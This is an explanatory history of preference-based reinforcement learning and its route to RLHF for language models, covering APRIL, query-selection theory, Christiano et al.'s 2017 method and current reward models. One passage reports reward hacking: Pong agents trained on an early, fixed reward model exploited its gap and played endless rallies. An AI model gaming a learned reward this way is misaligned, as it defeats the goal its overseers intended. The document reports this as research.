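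*Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann, 2016) removed the need for data collected in advance. In each round, the agent produced ten trajectories and asked for one comparison, or two in the first round. It then refitted the utility function, rescored every step recorded so far and moved the policy towards the better actions. A limit on how far the policy could move in one round kept its behaviour varied. On the acrobot, where a better policy reaches the goal sooner, the median result after 15 rounds was −211.3, compared with −385.2 for an earlier method by Wirth and Fürnkranz. The agent also did better than the 2014 method in the grid world. The preferences again came from a program, and for the acrobot the researchers ensured that every run produced a usable preference within three rounds, since random behaviour seldom reaches the goal.

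In a comparison of methods for fitting the utility function, a simple linear program took less than a tenth of a second, while a Bayesian method that tracked uncertainty took 80 to 150 seconds. The linear program did well on every task, though it was not always the best.

### Choosing the next comparison

If the expert will answer only a few dozen queries, it makes sense to choose them carefully. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, replaced the novelty bonus with a rule called expected utility of selection. The expert compares each new trajectory $\tau$ with the best one so far, $\tau^*$. The agent considers all the utility functions that fit the earlier answers and picks the trajectory with the highest value of

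$$\text{EUS}(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_U\big[\max\big(U(\tau),\, U(\tau^*)\big)\big].$$

Suppose only two utility functions fit the answers so far, they are equally plausible, and the current best trajectory scores 5 under both. Candidate A scores 6 under both. Candidate B scores 9 under one and 1 under the other, so its average is 5. But if B is bad, the expert will reject it and the agent will still have the trajectory worth 5. The expected utility of selection is therefore (9 + 5)/2 = 7 for B and 6 for A, so the agent shows B. This comparison is also more informative, since both utility functions already predict that A would win.

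With hundreds of clusters, the agent can't average over every utility function that fits the expert's earlier answers, so APRIL uses only two. It learns one as if the expert had preferred the new trajectory and the other as if the expert had rejected it, and weights each by how easily it fits the earlier answers.

The group tested APRIL on Mountain Car and the simulated cancer treatment, with 101 runs of each, and compared it with an inverse reinforcement learning method that received an expert demonstration at the start. That method found the best policy after about seven rounds in Mountain Car and two in the cancer task. APRIL, which received only one answer per round, caught up after 15 rounds in both. In the cancer task, the simulated expert preferred the treatment with the smallest sum of tumour size and toxicity after twelve months, which fixed the trade-off that comparisons were supposed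 to leave to the doctor.

These results show that about 15 comparisons can be enough, but they don't show that this was due to the selection rule, because neither task tested APRIL with random queries. The group did compare the rule with random selection on an artificial ranking problem, where random selection caught up as the number of dimensions rose from 10 to 100.

Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann's agent asked for a comparison between the most promising new trajectory and the best one so far, and relied on randomness in the policy for variety. They concluded from its results that complex directed exploration might be unnecessary. In Wilson's experiments, careful query selection helped greatly in Mountain Car and hardly at all on the bicycle, which suggests that its value depends on the task.

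Another option is to ask the expert to rate trajectories with numbers, as Daniel and colleagues (2014) did in *Active Reward Learning*. Ratings contain more information than the ranking they imply, but Wirth and colleagues thought it unclear whether people could supply the extra information reliably.

### Experts who make mistakes

APRIL assumed that the expert never errs. That assumption failed when the group moved to a real robot, as Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag report in *On-board Robot Interactive Training*. A small wheeled robot had to find and approach another robot with its lights on. The researchers acted as the experts, covering the robot's front sensors if the latest attempt was better than the best so far, the back sensors if it was worse, and the side sensors if it was neither.

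In all five runs, the robot reached its target after five answers. In one run, the expert gave a wrong answer at the third comparison, and the robot began to value having nothing in sight, but it recovered one round later. The task was easy, with 16 states and five actions. In a simulated grid world with 25 states, a quarter of the runs had still not succeeded after 60 answers.

To allow for mistakes, the group assumed that the expert errs only when the difference in utility between two trajectories is below an unknown threshold, which may vary from one answer to the next. If the highest possible threshold is 1, the expert prefers the better trajectory 67% of the time at a difference of 0.1, 92% of the time at 0.5, and always at 1 or more. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the expert would still err 27% of the time at a difference of 1.

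In their 2014 grid-world experiment, Akrour and colleagues varied both the simulated expert's reliability and the agent's estimate of it. When the agent's estimate was too low, the expert made more mistakes. An agent that gives the expert's answers less weight learns slowly, so it keeps showing the expert poor trajectories that are hard to tell apart. The expert then gives more wrong answers, which slow the learning further.

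### What theory can prove about queries

Later theoretical work gives guarantees for some ways of choosing queries. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that starts with a collection of old comparisons and can ask for $K$ new ones. For each query, the agent draws two plausible guesses about the utility function and how the task works. It computes the best policy for each guess and has the expert compare one run from each policy. The queries therefore tend to concern uncertainties that affect what the agent should do.

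They prove that, with high probability, the expected return of the final policy falls short of the best possible by at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{S^2 A H^3}{K}},$$

leaving out constants and logarithms, for a task with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps. Halving this limit takes four times as many comparisons. The limit also falls quickly with more old comparisons and with more competent people making them. The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, known features and answers that follow the Bradley–Terry model.

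Without old data, the formula gives a useful bound only after many comparisons. For 25 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, with rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can fall short of the best one by more than 10, and the formula drops below 10 only after about 31,000 comparisons. Practical methods have solved tasks of similar size with a few dozen. The theorem shows how the error shrinks, but it doesn't predict how many queries a real task needs or show that these queries are better than random ones.

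*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) proves guarantees for the losses during learning and the quality of the final policy. An improved version of its algorithm collects a batch of trajectory pairs and uses the statistical theory of experimental design to choose the most informative ones. Batches let several people answer at the same time.

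Another rule is to choose the query whose answer is expected to reveal the most about the utility function. Under this rule, unlike APRIL's, the expert may be asked to compare two bad trajectories if the answer would be informative. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) makes this practical for neural networks, whose many parameters make uncertainty hard to track. The method in *CRED* (2026) designs the environment as well as the trajectories, so that a query highlights the difference that matters. In a user study, its queries were easier to answer and took less mental effort.

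### The state of the field in 2017

According to the survey by Wirth and colleagues, the best methods in 2017 needed 5 to 40 preferences to find an optimal policy in classic test problems such as Mountain Car and pole balancing. In nearly all these tests, a program derived the preferences from known rewards.

Learning to play chess took far more comparisons. Wirth and Fürnkranz (2012, 2015) turned the annotations in databases of professional games into preferences and used them to learn a score for positions. Their program chose the move that led to the highest-scoring position. The program performed almost as well as it did with a near-optimal handcrafted scoring function, but the best results required 2.12 million preferences, even though people had already reduced each position to 15 features. At ten seconds per comparison, one person would need about 245 days without a break to provide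 that many. The annotators had also done the credit assignment, since they considered what was likely to follow when they marked a position.

The survey lists how to choose queries among the unsolved problems. Researchers had proposed several rules but had never compared them all, and nobody had properly combined learning about the expert with learning about the task. How to compare trajectories with different starting states was also unsolved. Wirth and colleagues suggested judging each trajectory by how much better it went than expected from its starting state.

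No utility-based method could handle incomparable trajectories by producing a set of policies to choose from. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) has since worked out how much data is needed when a comparison has four possible answers instead of two. It also shows that a four-answer model is inherently harder to fit, because the fitting can get stuck at a local optimum.

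It was also hard to tell which methods were better. Research groups used different test problems, or used the same problem with different noise, features or stopping rules, so their results were seldom comparable. But according to the survey, the biggest obstacle was the difficulty of the learning problem itself. The methods needed either a large number of preferences or a small set of well-chosen features, and choosing those features took the expert knowledge that PbRL was meant to make unnecessary.

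## What did Christiano et al. take from the field in 2017, and what did they change?

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used deep neural networks instead of the small sets of features that earlier PbRL methods relied on. This required far more comparisons, but it let agents learn Atari games from the images on the screen.

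Christiano et al. described their algorithm as following the same basic approach as Akrour's work of 2012 and 2014. They took their way of asking for comparisons from Wilson's group, and their way of choosing them resembled that of Daniel's group. The new contribution they claimed was scale.

| Inherited part | Earlier source | Change in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Learn a score from comparisons, then maximise it | Akrour's group, 2012 and 2014 | A neural network computes the score, and people compare short clips instead of whole trajectories |
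| Compare short pieces of behaviour | Wilson's group, 2012 | The pieces can start from different states, and people do the comparing instead of a program |
| Ask where the current estimate is uncertain | Daniel's group, 2014 | Disagreement between several networks measures the uncertainty |

Switching to clips reduced the human time needed for each comparison. Christiano et al. estimated that they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group but used less than ten times as much human time. An average comparison took a person 3 to 5 seconds.

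### How the method works

Three processes run side by side, and none has to wait for the others:

1. The agent acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm changes its policy to collect more predicted reward.
2. A program cuts clips of 1 to 2 seconds from the agent's behaviour and shows a person two at a time. The person picks the better clip, declares a tie or answers "can't tell".
3. The reward model, which is the network that predicts reward, learns to fit the person's answers.

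The reward model gives a reward $\hat r(o_t, a_t)$ to each step of a clip, where $o_t$ is what the agent observes and $a_t$ is what it does. The rewards add up to a score for the clip, and the Bradley–Terry model turns the difference between two scores into a probability $\hat P$ that the person prefers the first clip. A tie counts as half a win for each clip. The method discards pairs that the person can't compare, so it doesn't solve the problem of incomparable outcomes.

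People sometimes press the wrong key even when the better clip is obvious. The group therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random, which changes the predicted probability to

$$0.9\,\hat P + 0.1 \times 0.5.$$

If one clip scores 1 higher than the other, the plain model predicts that the person will choose it 73% of the time. The adjusted model predicts 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.05, or 71%. However large the difference, the adjusted prediction never rises above 95%. This limits the damage from careless answers. An answer that contradicts a score difference of 10 has a loss of about 10 under the plain logistic loss, but the adjustment caps the loss at about 3.

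The method trains three reward models, each on a different random sample of the answers, and the agent maximises the average of their rescaled rewards. To choose queries, the program draws ten times as many pairs of clips as it needs and selects those for which the three models' predictions vary most. For example, a pair whose first clip is given a 90%, 50% and 20% chance of winning is a better candidate than one whose first clip is given 72%, 70% and 68%.

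### What people taught the agents

Most of the experiments used tasks with a known reward function, which the group hid from the agent and used only to measure its performance. The group also removed other clues by blacking out the score in the Atari games and, in the robot tasks, keeping runs going after the robot fell over, because the agent could have learned from an early ending that something had gone wrong.

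On eight simulated robot tasks, people answered 700 queries per task. The agents trained on their answers did nearly as well on every task as agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as a simulated expert's to equally efficient. With 1,400 answers from the simulated expert, the agents did slightly better than with the true reward. Christiano et al. suggested that the learned reward guided the agents better because it gave credit for behaviour that usually leads to success.

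The seven Atari games were harder. When a simulated expert made the comparisons, the agents performed nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong after 3,300 comparisons, and reached that level more slowly on Seaquest and Qbert. On Space Invaders and Breakout they improved a lot but never matched it. The 5,500 human comparisons per game were usually about as useful as the same number of simulated ones, or slightly less so.

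The clearest failure was Qbert, where the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. But in the driving game Enduro, human answers led to better results than the standard reward-based algorithm. An untrained agent rarely overtakes another car by chance, so it seldom receives the game's reward, but people gave it credit for progress toward overtaking.

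The experiments included only one run per task with human answers, compared with three to five in the other conditions, so some of the differences may be luck. One of the researchers answered the queries for two of the robot tasks, and the contractors who answered the rest had detailed instructions. For the one-legged Hopper robot, they were told to prefer the clip in which its centre moved further right and to use height as a tiebreaker, which is close to a reward function written in words. The experiments show that lay people can communicate a goal that somebody has already specified, which is easier than communicating one that nobody can specify.

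Three further tasks had no reward function. Hopper learned to do repeated backflips from 900 queries in less than an hour. A two-legged robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 queries, and an agent playing Enduro learned to keep level with other cars from about 1,300. The method is meant for tasks like these, but the researchers answered all the queries themselves, and their only evidence of how well it had worked was videos.

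### Which parts mattered

Christiano and colleagues also removed or changed parts of the method one at a time, using a simulated expert. Asking for comparisons throughout training mattered most. When the reward model learned only from comparisons made at the start, it captured only part of the goal, and the agent exploited the gap. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so they played endless rallies. A learned reward can be hacked just like a hand-written one, and it needs new comparisons to correct it as the agent's behaviour changes.

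Choosing queries by disagreement was much less valuable, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing them at random. The group called this rule a crude approximation and thought it would be better to estimate how useful each answer would be, as Akrour's group had tried to do in APRIL.

Christiano et al. also tried training the reward model on the exact total reward of each clip instead of on comparisons. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better, even though exact totals contain more information. This was probably because the rewards varied widely in size, which made them hard to predict. On Atari, where the rewards had been reduced more or less to their sign, neither kind of feedback was consistently better. So comparisons may be useful even where someone could supply accurate numbers.

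The robots also learned more from clips than from single frames. Longer clips provided more information per clip but less per frame, so the group looked for the shortest clips that people could judge without spending most of their time working out what was happening.

### Which open problems did this solve?

The survey by Wirth and colleagues, published in December 2017, covers this work but still lists comparisons between different starting states as an open problem. The clips in the 2017 experiments generally started from different states, and most of the agents learned anyway, partly because contractors were told to judge only what happened in the clip and ignore how the agent had got there. They might therefore prefer a clip that opens with a pendulum already upright to one in which the agent is skilfully swinging it up. That is acceptable if the reward model is supposed to learn that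 upright is good, since reinforcement learning can work out how to get there. It would be a problem if people judged skill instead. The group had a practical solution, but no guarantee that it would work with other people or tasks.

The method also removed the need for hand-chosen features, but it took far more comparisons than the 5 to 40 that earlier methods typically needed on simple tasks. Christiano et al. included a simple pendulum task to compare their method with that earlier work, but the smallest number of comparisons they tried on it was 350. Wirth and colleagues concluded that deep networks had overcome the scaling problem but required a large number of preferences.

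Christiano and colleagues reasonably argued that once human time costs about as much as computing, there is less to gain from reducing the number of comparisons. Training an agent on one Atari game cost about $25 in computing, while 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. The people making the comparisons also saw little of the training. Their 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips contained 275,000 steps, about 0.5% of the 50 million that the agent took.

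### From video games to language models

Leike, Krueger and colleagues then treated the method as a way to make AI systems do what people want. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposed learning a reward model from a user's feedback and training an agent to maximise it, which separates what the agent should achieve from how to achieve it. They assumed that people can often judge results more easily than produce them. For tasks too complex for people to judge unaided, they suggested that agents trained this way could help them evaluate the next agent.

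Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) traces the move to language models to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), which already used a reward model and a penalty for moving too far from the original model. People in that study chose among four pieces of generated text, and work on summarisation in 2020 switched to pairs, according to *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023). For InstructGPT in 2022, OpenAI used about 10,000 examples to train a model to follow instructions, then fitted a reward model to comparisons on 33,000 prompts and used 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. OpenAI trained ChatGPT, released later that year, in nearly the same way.

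Language models removed some of the old difficulties. Two answers to the same prompt start from the same state, as Wilson's snippets did, so neither has an easier start. The reward model scores a complete answer, so it doesn't have to divide the credit among steps. The agent also starts as a capable language model, whereas the Atari agents began by acting at random.

The InstructGPT recipe finishes training the reward model before reinforcement learning begins, the same order that led to endless rallies in Pong. The penalty for moving away from the original model reduces this risk by keeping answers closer to the kind people have judged. Some later developers also repeated the process. For example, Lambert counts five RLHF steps in the published account of Meta's Llama 2.

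### What reward models do now

In early 2023, RLHF received most of the attention in post-training, the work done on a language model after its initial training on large amounts of text. RLHF is now one part of a larger process. Lambert describes three main methods: imitating good answers, learning from preferences, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the result, such as by comparing it with the known solution to a maths problem.

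*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes preference-based reward models as broadly applicable but opaque, and verifiable rewards as reliable but limited to results that a program can check. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) adds a third kind of reward for open-ended tasks, based on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for an answer. A language model checks each criterion, and a formula combines the results into a reward.

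Developers differ on whether they still need a separate reward model. *GLM-5* (2026) trained a large language model with a combination of fixed rules, trained models that score outcomes, and language models that act as judges. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) dropped conventional reward models that output a single number. On tasks that are hard to verify, the language model itself judges answers using rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answers. The developers report that this requires few human annotations.

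Cost is one reason for this shift. Lambert estimates that a human preference costs a dollar or more and an AI judgement less than a cent, but adds that AI feedback has not fully replaced human data. He describes human preferences as noisy with little bias, and AI preferences as consistent but more biased.

Rubrics also bring back some of the choices PbRL was meant to avoid. Lambert's book includes a prompt for a language model to write a rubric for science questions, with weights of 1 to 5 for desirable features and −1 or −2 for common mistakes. Such weights are no easier to justify than a value of −60 for a death.

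### Where did RLHF come from?

The name RLHF is newer than the method. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* traces the name to papers from 2021 and 2022 and says it initially meant the same thing as preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL). The survey also says that Christiano's group used the term PbRL, but the phrase appears in the 2017 paper only in the titles of cited works.

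The survey by Kaufmann and colleagues traces modern RLHF to the two PbRL papers of 2011. Two of its four authors, Weng and Hüllermeier, had worked on PbRL. Lambert instead begins with TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2008. In TAMER, a person rates the agent's actions as it learns, and the agent learns to predict the ratings and choose actions it expects to be rated highly.

Accounts of TAMER differ on what the ratings mean. Christiano et al. and Lambert describe the learned ratings as a reward. Kaufmann et al. interpret them as the long-term value of an action, in which case the agent can simply choose the action with the highest predicted rating. If they are right, the person has already done the credit assignment, whereas the 2017 method leaves much of it to reinforcement learning.

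"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" supports Kaufmann's account of what the 2017 method was based on. Christiano et al. credit Akrour and Wilson with the approach. They describe TAMER's algorithm as less similar, but note that TAMER also learned a reward function and used real human feedback. Lambert's history doesn't really contradict this, because Lambert deliberately concentrates on recent work leading to ChatGPT and refers readers elsewhere for the wider literature on preferences.

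The answer also depends on what RLHF includes. Kaufmann's group now uses it as the broader term for learning from comparisons, ratings, corrections and advice in natural language. By that definition, TAMER was already RLHF three years before the Athens conference, and PbRL is one branch of the field. If RLHF means fitting a reward model to comparisons, Akrour's work is more clearly its predecessor.

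Lambert and colleagues trace a much longer history through economics, psychology and control theory, starting with a passage in the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662 on weighing good and evil by their probability. They explain where the idea of measuring preferences came from but say little about who developed the algorithm. They also note that the RLHF literature seldom mentions inverse reinforcement learning, though it is closely related to reward modelling, and attribute this to the engineering path that led to a stable method.
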